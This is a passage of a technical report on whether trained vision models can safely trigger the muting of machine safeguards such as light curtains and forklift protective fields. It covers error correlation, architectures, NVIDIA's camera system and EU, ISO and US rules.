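Evidence is mixed on how much the errors of different vision-language models overlap. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 models from eight families on questions about images. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. On one benchmark, the 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the correlation between models of different architectures as low, on a benchmark of college subjects. The overlap evidently depends on the models and the questions, so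 a manufacturer cannot apply a figure from one test to a conveyor.

Even a small correlation undoes most of the calculated benefit. If two models have the same error probability p and their errors have a correlation r, the probability that both are wrong is

P = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at one in 1,000:

| Correlation r | Both wrong | Compared with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
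| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times |
| 0.53 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 530 times |

At a correlation of 0.53, the second model only about halves the false permissions. Bugaud measured that correlation on questions that the models often got wrong, and rare errors may overlap more or less than frequent ones. Common causes also account for most of the remaining risk with a pair of muting sensors, but an engineer can reduce them by separating the sensors' brackets and cables. Two models may have been trained on many of the same images, and an engineer can't remove that overlap after training.

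Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Those results concern text, but *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples with images in which three independently trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the relevant part of the picture. A rule requiring confident, unanimous answers would have accepted these.

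A second channel that works on a different physical principle is more promising. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot whose risk assessment called for PL d or e. Its laser sensor detected the reflective strips on safety vests well up to 4 m away, but not when something covered the strips or the person wore no vest. A camera with a trained model also detected people well and did not depend on the vest. The two can still fail together, for example when a load hides the whole person. A manufacturer would again need about three million trials, with both sensors observing the same person each time, to claim from tests alone that such a pair has an error rate below one in a million.

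## Where in such a system could a learned signal be used?

A designer could use a learned signal as the only trigger, as one of two required signals, as a veto, or as a selector among settings that somebody has already checked. On the pallet conveyor, the uses compare as follows:

| Use of the model | Rule | Worst result of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Only trigger | mute if the model outputs "pallet, no person" | the curtain is off with a person in the opening |
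| One of two signals | mute if a load blocks one beam AND the model agrees | the same, whenever a pallet is there |
| Veto | mute if all the usual conditions hold AND the model does not object | a missed person has only the ordinary muting protection |
| Selector | the model picks a preset opening, and rated sensors check that it fits | a lost minute or two, if the check is complete |

### As the only trigger

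Bypassing a safety function when a system detects material rather than a person is an accepted idea in machine safety. SICK's *Identifying, assessing and minimizing risks* lists this among the ordinary options for reducing risk. Relying on a trained model alone to make the distinction would be new.

Suppose a worker crouches behind a tall load to pick up a torn label, and the model outputs "pallet, no person". The worker then follows the load into the beams. The light curtain detects the worker, but the control system mutes its stop signal. A muting time limit of 12 s hardly helps, since a person can get through the opening in a second or two.

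On the docking robot, the model would have to identify the charging station and establish that nobody is near it. If it misidentified a workbench as the station, the robot would mute its protective fields and drive at anyone working there. The safety-rated speed monitor would still limit the robot to 0.3 m/s, but even at that speed it could pin the person against the bench.

Smart Process Gating is the closest certified arrangement to a model acting alone, because it also uses a single signal that is not safety-rated to prepare the light curtain for a load. A model acting alone lacks the two safeguards of Smart Process Gating, which are the 4 s window and the timing that leaves no room for a person ahead of the load. The hand-detecting table saw also relies on a model alone, but only to add protection.

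### As one of two required signals

Now suppose the designer keeps muting sensor M1 and replaces M2 with the model. If each gave a wrong signal once in 1,000 cases and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in a million. That figure applies only when neither signal should be present. When somebody walks in beside a pallet, M1 is right to signal a load, so the probability of a false permission is

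P(beam blocked) × P(model misses the person) = 1 × 1/1,000

With one such encounter an hour, that makes 10⁻³ false permissions per hour, exactly as many as with the model alone.

| At the opening | State of M1 | What a false permission takes |
|---|---|---|
| a pallet with a person beside it | the pallet blocks it | the model misses the person |
| a person alone, standing in the beam | the person blocks it | the model mistakes the person for a pallet |
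| a person who has not reached the beam | clear | a sensor fault and a model error together |

Only the last row benefits from multiplying two small probabilities. Without M2, there is also no length check to distinguish a leg from a load.

The arrangement resembles ordinary two-sensor muting, especially the version ABB recommends, which combines two different kinds of sensor. But in ordinary muting neither sensor has to detect people, because the load keeps them out. If the load still keeps people out, a model that only recognises pallets may be good enough as the second signal, and if the model mistook a shadow for a pallet, M1 would catch the error. If the opening is wider than the load, the beam does nothing to protect a person in the gap.

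The docking robot has the same weakness. Its position one metre from the charging marker could serve as the other signal, but that signal would be correct even when a technician is kneeling at the charger to clean the contacts, so it could not show whether anyone is there.

A useful second signal would have to change when a person is present. A rated scanner that covers the gap beside the load would do this. But it could also stop the machine by itself, so the model would not be needed for safety.

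### As a veto

In this arrangement the muting system is complete without the model:

muting active = all the usual conditions AND no objection from the model

If the model misses somebody riding on a pallet, the system mutes the light curtain, as it would have done with no camera installed. If the model detects the rider, the curtain stays on and the machine stops. The system must also keep the curtain on if the program crashes or a cable breaks.

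The closest certified arrangement is the muting enable, and a designer could connect the model to that input. The CODESYS block requires the enable only until the second sensor has switched, so withdrawing it later may have no effect. The camera therefore needs a separate stop input to stop the machine if someone appears halfway through the 8.5 s of muting.

The veto remains harmless only while everything else stays as it was. Suppose the model misses a share m of the people in the opening, and people enter it k times as often as before because they trust the camera or because the plant has removed a swing door. Then

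new risk / old risk = m × k

A model that misses one person in four cuts the risk by three-quarters if people's behaviour doesn't change, but the risk returns to its original level if they enter four times as often.

At 30 pallets an hour, a model that wrongly rejects 1% of them stops the line about seven times a day. If the stop comes while the pallet is in the beams, an operator has to use the override to move it out. It is better to hold each pallet in front of M1 until the model has cleared it, so that a false rejection causes only a pause.

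The docking robot could wait at its entry position, with its fields still active, until the camera no longer detects anyone near the charger. If the camera missed someone, the robot would dock as it does today.

### As a selector among checked settings

A model could also propose a protective field while the robot's safety PLC rejects any field too short for the measured speed. At 1.5 m/s, the MiR250 needs its 1,930 mm field. If the model proposed 835 mm, the PLC would keep the 1,930 mm field. If the model proposed 2,625 mm, the PLC would allow it, and the robot would stop earlier than necessary.

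The model can save time by choosing the robot's speed, though it can't shorten the field at a given speed. Suppose someone is working 1.2 m beyond the point where the robot turns. At 1.5 m/s, the field would reach that person before the turn, and the robot would stop. If the model slowed the robot to below 0.9 m/s in time, the 835 mm field would not reach the person, and the robot could turn without stopping. A wrong prediction would cause an unnecessary delay or an ordinary protective stop.

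Certified field switching works similarly, and so does SICK's system for Universal Robots arms, which allows a smaller field only after a safety signal confirms that the arm is in reduced mode. In both of those systems the safety-rated signal makes the selection, whereas here it only checks the model's selection, and the check has to cover everything that makes a setting safe. The check can't do that for the docking robot if "fields muted" is one of the settings, because the PLC can confirm that the robot is driving at no more than 0.3 m/s, but not that it is at a charger or that nobody is there. The model is then effectively the only trigger for muting again.

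On the conveyor, the model might choose between an opening for loads 800 mm wide and one for loads 1,200 mm wide. Choosing the wider opening for a narrow load would leave 400 mm of width unguarded. Safety-rated distance sensors that measure the load could block that error, but they could also select the opening without the model. The model would then be useful mainly for preparing the line before the load arrived.

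*Certify, Then Select* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this arrangement for learned robot controllers. The controller generates candidate movements, a separate check certifies some of them, and a learned critic picks from those. The paper proves that every certified movement the robot carries out meets the safety request, whichever critic makes the choice. The proof assumes that the robot stays within a set distance of its predicted path and the hazard within a set distance of its forecast. To calibrate the forecast, the paper also assumes that the hazard does not react to the robot. People in a shared aisle do react, for instance by stepping aside, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply there. This is a research method with no safety rating.

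### Limits that change with the situation

Researchers have proposed going further and letting a machine work out its limits while it runs. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for machines that have to cooperate even though their manufacturers don't know each other's designs. A ConSert contains several guarantees, each tied to conditions. For example, a hypothetical ConSert for a mobile robot might permit 2.0 m/s if the doors to the aisle are locked, 1.0 m/s if a rated scanner reports the crossing clear, and 0.3 m/s otherwise.

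Nothing in the ConSert itself is learned. Experts write the variants in advance, and an independent body or other qualified people check the safety argument before issuing the certificate. At run time the machine only evaluates simple yes-or-no rules. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a baler that controls a tractor's speed and steering. The tractor and any added sensors determine which guarantees they can give. The baler combines these with its own guarantees and may set a maximum speed based on the result.

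According to *WAP* (2021), an article on machine-readable safety specifications, any run-time analysis with a yes-or-no result can in principle serve as evidence for a condition. A camera model's "area clear" output would fit this format. A ConSert would define where the learned signal is used, but its issuer would still need proof that the signal was reliable enough for the speed it allowed.

Situation-aware dynamic risk assessment (SINADRA), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, estimates how dangerous the current situation is. It uses a Bayesian network to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes from observations, which can include lighting, weather, road layout and how people and vehicles interact. Experts choose the factors and can use machine learning to build the model's predictions. For example, if a worker is walking in the same direction as the robot, the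 network might assign a low probability to their paths crossing, and the robot could keep its speed.

Schneider and colleagues expect that parts of the risk assessment may not reach a safety rating, and they give final responsibility for safety to a conventional layer beneath such a model. More generally, they think it is typically necessary to remove safety responsibility from a system's trained components. On this view, SINADRA belongs with the veto and the selector.

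Fraunhofer IESE applied both methods to mobile robots with Hitachi. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) explains that existing safety concepts either separate people from robots or stop a robot whenever its path overlaps a worst-case area around a worker. Fraunhofer IESE predicts a 20% cut in movement time where people and robots move in similar directions, equivalent to a 25% higher average speed. The project evaluated the concept in simulation, so the figure is not a warehouse measurement, and it doesn't apply to people who cross the robot's path.

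A second simulation shows when such gains disappear. In *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans* (Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues, 2024), robots crossed a grid of 32 by 32 cells with a pedestrian zone down the middle. Under the static rule, robots always drove through that zone at half speed. Under the dynamic rule, they drove at full speed but kept out of the 3 by 3 cells around each person. Both rules were fixed, with no learning, and the robots had perfect information about everyone's position.

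In an empty zone, an average trip takes 41.5 steps at full speed and about 62.5 under the static rule, so the dynamic rule can raise the number of trips by at most about half. The gain shrank as people were added, and with about 25 in the zone, the robots did better under the static rule. With 5 by 5 cells around each person, the break-even point was only about nine people.

Saffre and colleagues also tried a version that handles missing position data by letting robots enter a cell when the probability that a person is nearby is low enough. They do not currently recommend it because it protects people less well. They note that a robot can drive safely without knowing where a person is if it is 99.9999% certain that the person is at least 8 m away, but not if it is only 85% sure that the person is exactly 10 m to the south. A learned trigger would likewise be more useful with a reliable minimum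 distance than with a precise but uncertain position.

In a small trial, Bricher and Müller measured a gain of up to 15% for robot cells. In the EU project RoboSAPIENS, the research institute Fraunhofer IFF is testing a fenceless cell in which the robot adapts its speed and behaviour to the detected risk, according to All About Industries. Pilz, TÜV Süd and B&R are working on a related demonstration at the research factory SmartFactory-KL that combines a laser scanner with a radar at a danger point to keep production fast.

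### NVIDIA's cameras at the loading dock

The chip company NVIDIA has published a design in which AI perception switches off a robot's protection. Its Halos platform for robotics includes software for fixed cameras that monitor a site from outside the robot. The main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. According to NVIDIA, the forklift's own sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The camera system therefore mutes the forklift's onboard safety system when it detects no people in the loading area.

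NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* gives the rule as

mute = forklift in trailer AND person count is zero AND nobody in restricted area

The same camera-perception pipeline supplies all three conditions, so its output is the only trigger. The person count is the most vulnerable to error. The software adds one when it detects a person crossing a virtual line into the trailer and subtracts one when it detects a person crossing back.

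Suppose the cameras detect a worker crossing the restricted area, but a stack of goods hides the worker stepping into the trailer. The restricted area is now clear and the count is still zero. If the forklift is in the trailer, the rule mutes its safety system with the worker in front of it. A person detector that checked the trailer might find the worker a second later, but the count stays wrong until something corrects it. NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the decision logic to the integrator and allows additional sensors, so an integrator could add a rated sensor.

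The design handles many technical faults cautiously. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, such as those taken after a light has failed. NVIDIA says the forklift's own safety functions then come back on. Certain faults also keep them on until an external controller requests a release, which resets the software's internal state. If that reset sets the count to zero while somebody is in the trailer, the next forklift would drive in with its protection muted.

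Some default settings are slow compared with a light curtain. The decision software receives a sign of life from its gateway every two seconds, and the default limit is ten missed signals, or about 20 s. A separate limit on the age of decisions may take effect sooner. In NVIDIA's other example, a humanoid robot slows when a person is between 1 m and 2 m away and makes an emergency stop below 1 m. Someone walking towards it covers the last metre in about 0.6 s. If no command arrives during a 100 ms window, the receiver keeps using the previous command, whereas a safety scanner's outputs go to zero when the connection fails. An integrator would have to recalculate the distances and delays for a real robot.

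NVIDIA describes the underlying operating system as certified to automotive safety standards, and the trailer example as a safety concept that TÜV Rheinland has inspected. That inspection does not certify a finished muting function. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe version 1.2.1 of the camera software as early access and warn against using its alpha features in production. NVIDIA's inspection lab also issues certificates, but customers take these to an outside agency for final certification.

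Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building NVIDIA's hardware and operating system into its own system for detecting people. The system uses sensors on the robot, so it doesn't depend on cameras around the site. Quartz (2026) reports that the two companies plan to evaluate Digit in NVIDIA's lab before seeking third-party certification.

### Do fewer stops make up for the risk?

A forklift that stops for every trailer wall is hardly worth buying, and worst-case limits slow a robot even when the building is empty. NVIDIA concludes that with external cameras safety and productivity "are no longer in tension", but it reports no measured gain in throughput and no rate of missed people. The mute rule still involves that tension, because each extra minute of muting speeds up loading but also extends the time in which a missed person has no protection.

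The safety argument is better. Someone has to go to the machine to clear each unnecessary stop, and frequent stops are a well-documented motive for defeating safeguards. Schneider and colleagues point out that overly cautious driving by automated cars doesn't necessarily improve safety and may reduce it.

Whether preventing nuisance stops outweighs the added false permissions depends on figures that nobody seems to have measured. Suppose a learned trigger prevents 2,000 nuisance stops a year on a line that runs for 6,000 hours, and causes 10⁻³ false permissions per hour, or six a year. If one in 1,000 of those stops would have led someone to reach past a safeguard, the trigger prevents two dangerous acts and adds six dangerous situations. If the rate is one in 100, it prevents 20 dangerous acts. The comparison must also exclude stops that ordinary muting already prevents and those that a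 guide rail or a better-placed sensor would have prevented without a model.

A cautious model can bring back nuisance stops. Schneider and colleagues describe software that estimates how likely a trained model is to be wrong, and report that the estimate is often so high that the system would react too frequently. Combining estimates from several moments reduces the problem, but may not help when a person stays hidden.

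Outside cameras are easier to justify at blind corners. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes virtual tripwires and zones for mobile robots in aisles and at intersections, where racks block the view of the robot's own sensors. A camera there could slow a robot before its scanners could detect anyone. If the camera missed a person, the robot would still have its scanners, unlike the forklift in the trailer.

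## What do current laws and standards say about learning in a safety function?

European law permits a learned trigger, but from 20 January 2027 it will often require an outside body to assess one. On that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 as the main law for new machines. The standards that could help an assessor judge a trained model are mostly guidance or drafts.

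### When an outside body must assess a product

Under the regulation, a safety component is a part sold separately to perform a safety function. The definition includes software, so a person-detection model sold as a download could be one.

Annex I of the regulation lists products that need stricter assessment. Two of the six categories in Part A concern learning. The first is safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The second is machinery with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately. In that case, the stricter assessment covers only the learning system.

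The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, describes third-party assessment as compulsory for all six categories of Part A products. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has officially put forward for this work, examines the design, approves the manufacturer's quality system or checks the individual machine.

Part B includes protective devices that detect people, such as light curtains and scanners, and the logic units they connect to. The manufacturer may assess these products itself, but only if harmonised standards specific to that type of product cover all the relevant requirements and the product follows them. Pallet conveyors and driverless trucks are in neither part, so their manufacturers assess them without a notified body.

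Certificates from type examinations under the old directive stay valid until they expire. The hand-detecting table saw has a certificate of this kind.

### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

A manufacturer would normally train a model, freeze it and deliver the same file to every customer. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether Part A covers such a model.

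Cristal Standards (2025) argues in a blog post that a model frozen after training still falls under the stricter rules of Part A, because it evolved during training and the results appear during operation. Most machine-learning components would then face those rules. The reasons for putting a product in Part A support this reading. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and both apply to a frozen person detector.

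The regulation's wording suggests instead that a frozen model is not "self-evolving". The regulation requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour after it goes on sale, and a frozen model has no such evolution. If every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would also add nothing to "machine learning". This narrow reading is therefore more natural, but neither a blog post nor a reading of the text settles the question. A manufacturer should check for European Commission guidance and get the notified body's view in writing.

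For many products the answer makes little difference:

| Learned trigger | Keeps learning after delivery | Frozen before delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Person-detecting camera sold separately | notified body | notified body, unless specific harmonised standards cover it |
| Camera system that a conveyor builder makes for its own machines | notified body, for that system | notified body on the broad reading, builder's own assessment on the narrow one |

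A separately sold camera falls under Part B even if it is not self-evolving. Its manufacturer would probably need a notified body anyway, because the IEC 61496 series has no part for cameras with trained models. The dispute matters most to a conveyor builder that trains its own model. On the narrow reading, the builder could itself approve the same model and camera that a separate supplier would have to submit to a notified body.

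### Limits on what a learning machine may change

The regulation allows a machine to keep learning, but the manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A muting system would break this rule if it learned from a week of uneventful operation to ignore the area beside the pallet.

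Three further requirements apply to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with some autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- They must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- Someone must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The rules on operating modes make it hard to replace the welding cell's teaching-mode switch with a camera. If a machine runs with a protective device disabled, the regulation requires a selector that locks in each position. The selected mode must allow hazardous movement only under reduced risk and while someone holds a control, and it must prevent anyone from starting that movement by acting on the machine's sensors. If the mode cannot meet all these conditions, the selector must activate other protection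 that makes the area safe.

Another selection method is acceptable if it restricts functions to certain categories of operator. An access code would qualify, but a camera that judged from appearance whether someone was a programmer would be much harder to defend.

### What remains of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies a safety component as high-risk if the product it belongs to needs third-party assessment. Machinery was originally to fall fully under both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 2026, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few articles of the Act now apply directly to machinery, including the classification rule and one on testing in real-world conditions.

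The Commission must reintroduce the other high-risk requirements by adding them to the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. From January 2027 until the acts apply, a learned trigger must meet the Machinery Regulation without the added requirements.

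High-risk status depends on third-party assessment, so the dispute over frozen models also affects whether these future requirements apply. Under the narrow reading, the conveyor builder's own camera would not need assessment by a notified body and would not be subject to the high-risk rules.

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI used only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or non-safety quality control, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger people. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by selling a muting camera as a productivity tool, because a wrong output could switch off the light curtain. A camera that can only veto muting would also count if its supplier intended it to reduce the risk to people. A model that only suggests robot speeds might not count if a safety-rated check rejects every unsafe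 suggestion.

*AI omnibus* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the end of double assessment and claims savings of up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards once did. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-risk body Eurogip, says the obligations have moved rather than disappeared, and that their effect depends on the delegated acts. That seems right, because a rule that required only "appropriate accuracy" would help an assessor very little with a muting trigger.

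### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the first international document devoted to AI in functional safety. It is a technical report that describes risks and methods, and a manufacturer cannot claim conformity with it as with a standard.

The report sorts AI in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes how the AI can affect safety. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes level A1 as AI that is part of a safety system and makes automated decisions, and level D as AI that is outside the safety function and cannot affect it because the designer has separated the two well enough. Between these, A2 covers AI that only supports a safety system, for instance with diagnostics. B1 and B2 cover AI used as a development tool, and C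 covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.

The technology class describes how well existing safety methods work for the AI. These methods are sufficient to build and review Class I technology, but they are only partly sufficient for Class II and do not work for Class III.

The four possible uses of a model on the pallet conveyor would probably fall as follows:

| Use of the model | Likely usage level |
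|---|---|
| Only trigger for muting | A1 |
| One of two required signals | A1 |
| Veto on top of complete muting | D if it can only withhold muting, otherwise C |
| Selector among checked settings | D if a rated check rejects every unsafe choice, otherwise C or A1 |

If the plant widened the opening and relied on the veto to keep people out, the veto would move to A1 with no change to the software.

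The class is harder to determine. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), a late draft of the report, states that a model is easier to reconcile with safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects its input and output. Such a relationship exists between a blocked beam and an object in its path. No known equation describes what a person looks like behind a stack of cartons, so a person detector can hardly be Class I. Whether it belongs in Class II or III depends on what the manufacturer can demonstrate by other means.

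The draft also warns that training can steer a model away from rare but real cases. On the conveyor, a person riding on a pallet is one such case. If a model keeps learning after testing, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined.

The draft describes several architectures for making AI safer, including combinations of diverse models and a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits. This function resembles the PLC that rejects a protective field too short for the robot's speed.

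Combining the two scales gives only a qualitative ranking of risk. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* notes that the technical report does not translate its results into safety integrity levels. An assessor therefore cannot look up "A1, Class II" and conclude that a muting trigger reaches PL d.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* also keeps AI out of the safety function. Its model helps operators see where escaped hydrogen may spread, a use the paper treats as level D, while an independent, conventional system carries out the emergency shutdown.

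### The standards still in preparation

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor, the technical specification TS 22440. The first part, registered in 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain requirements. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes the second as guidance. The third gives examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards catalogue. DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* describes Part 3 as intended for use alongside the applicable functional-safety standards, so the series will not replace ISO 13849-1 or IEC 61508.

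A machinery-specific document, ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), gives examples of machine learning with and without safety implications, but it is only about five pages long. IEC's unfinished standard for sensors that classify objects is the most relevant of the newer machinery documents to a learned trigger.

*AI at work* (2021) explains that ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 derive from a general standard, IEC 61508. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend "artificial intelligence – fault correction" for SIL 2 and above. This is its only entry on AI, and it covers programs that predict and correct faults, not programs that recognise people. A developer may still use the technique after justifying it and getting the assessor's agreement, so the standard does not ban AI, though people sometimes quote it as doing so. IEC has been revising the standard, so designers should check whether the entry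 still stands.

Even with the entry, the standard is not easy to apply to a trained model. TR 5469 has a long annex that considers which software techniques in IEC 61508 still work for AI. Source-code review, for example, is of little use for a trained model.

### Rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for machinery. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, holds employers responsible for guarding the machines their workers use.

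OSHA's rule for mechanical power presses permits muting a presence-sensing device during the upstroke, when the press is opening, for purposes such as ejecting parts. The machine's position triggers the muting, and a switch can confirm that position. The rule also allows a presence-sensing device to start the press, but under much stricter conditions, including validation by an outside body. A learned trigger is more like the second case, because a wrong signal can expose someone to a closing machine.

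Two voluntary American standards are also relevant. ANSI B11.19 covers safeguards, including muting, and R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. A customer can make either binding by contract.

### What is prohibited, permitted or not covered

For a learned trigger in the EU, the rules lead to the following positions:

| Question | Position |
|---|---|
| May the model change its own muting rules on site if this could cause harm? | prohibited |
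| May it keep learning within limits that the manufacturer has set? | permitted after assessment by a notified body |
| May a company sell a frozen person detector as a safety component? | permitted after assessment, in practice probably by a notified body |
| May a builder use its own frozen model in an unlisted machine? | permitted after assessment, but who must assess it is disputed |
| How many false permissions may a learned muting trigger cause? | no specific figure in any of these laws and standards |
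| How many people, in which postures and clothing, must testers use? | no specific test for a muting trigger |

The last two questions decide whether the trigger is safe enough. A notified body can still approve a product without such a standard, as the BGHM did with the table saw by writing its own conditions. Another body might set different conditions for a similar product, and a buyer would have no common measure for comparing the two certificates.

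### Updating the model

Suppose the conveyor's camera keeps stopping the line because a customer has switched to black shrink-wrap, so someone retrains the model on pictures of the new pallets. The retrained model stops the line less often, but it might also miss more people crouching behind the load.

The tester should first run both versions on recorded encounters with people that were not used to train either version, and look for anyone whom only the old version detected. To support an error rate of one in a million from tests alone, the tester would have to repeat the 12.5 years of trials from the earlier example, so a model updated every year would be replaced long before its tests were finished. The manufacturer would need another argument for why evidence from version 1 still applies.

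The response time also has to be measured again. If version 2 takes 0.05 s longer, a person walks another 80 mm before the machine reacts, and any separation distance based on the camera must increase by that much. The installer then has to repeat the on-site checks, including the self-tests and the check that the machine stops when the camera fails.

Who is responsible depends on who made the change. Under the Machinery Regulation, a person who carries out a "substantial modification" becomes the manufacturer and must repeat the conformity assessment for the affected machine. A software change can qualify, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

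1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The change in risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

If the supplier planned for updates from the start, version 2 does not meet the first condition and is not a substantial modification. The supplier must still keep its products in conformity. If a notified body has examined the design, the supplier would normally have to report any change that could affect conformity, and the notified body would decide whether the certificate needs an addition.

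If the plant retrains the model itself, the outcome depends on the third condition. If the plant finds that version 2 misses more people and adds swing doors with switches wired to the safety controller, it has made a substantial modification and takes on the manufacturer's duties. If it goes back to version 1 instead, it needs no new doors and probably no new conformity assessment. The case is harder if the plant never notices the extra misses, because the change may well have required new protection but nothing prompts anyone to check whether it did.

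Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. If they modify a product already on the market in a way that might affect compliance, they become its manufacturer, whether or not the machine needs new guards.

The regulation also makes it harder to update a model without a record. A machine must be able to identify its installed safety software and must collect evidence of changes. The log of uploaded safety versions must cover five years after each upload. After an accident, an investigator could find out that version 2 was running, but would need the old and new test results to determine whether version 1 would have detected the person.
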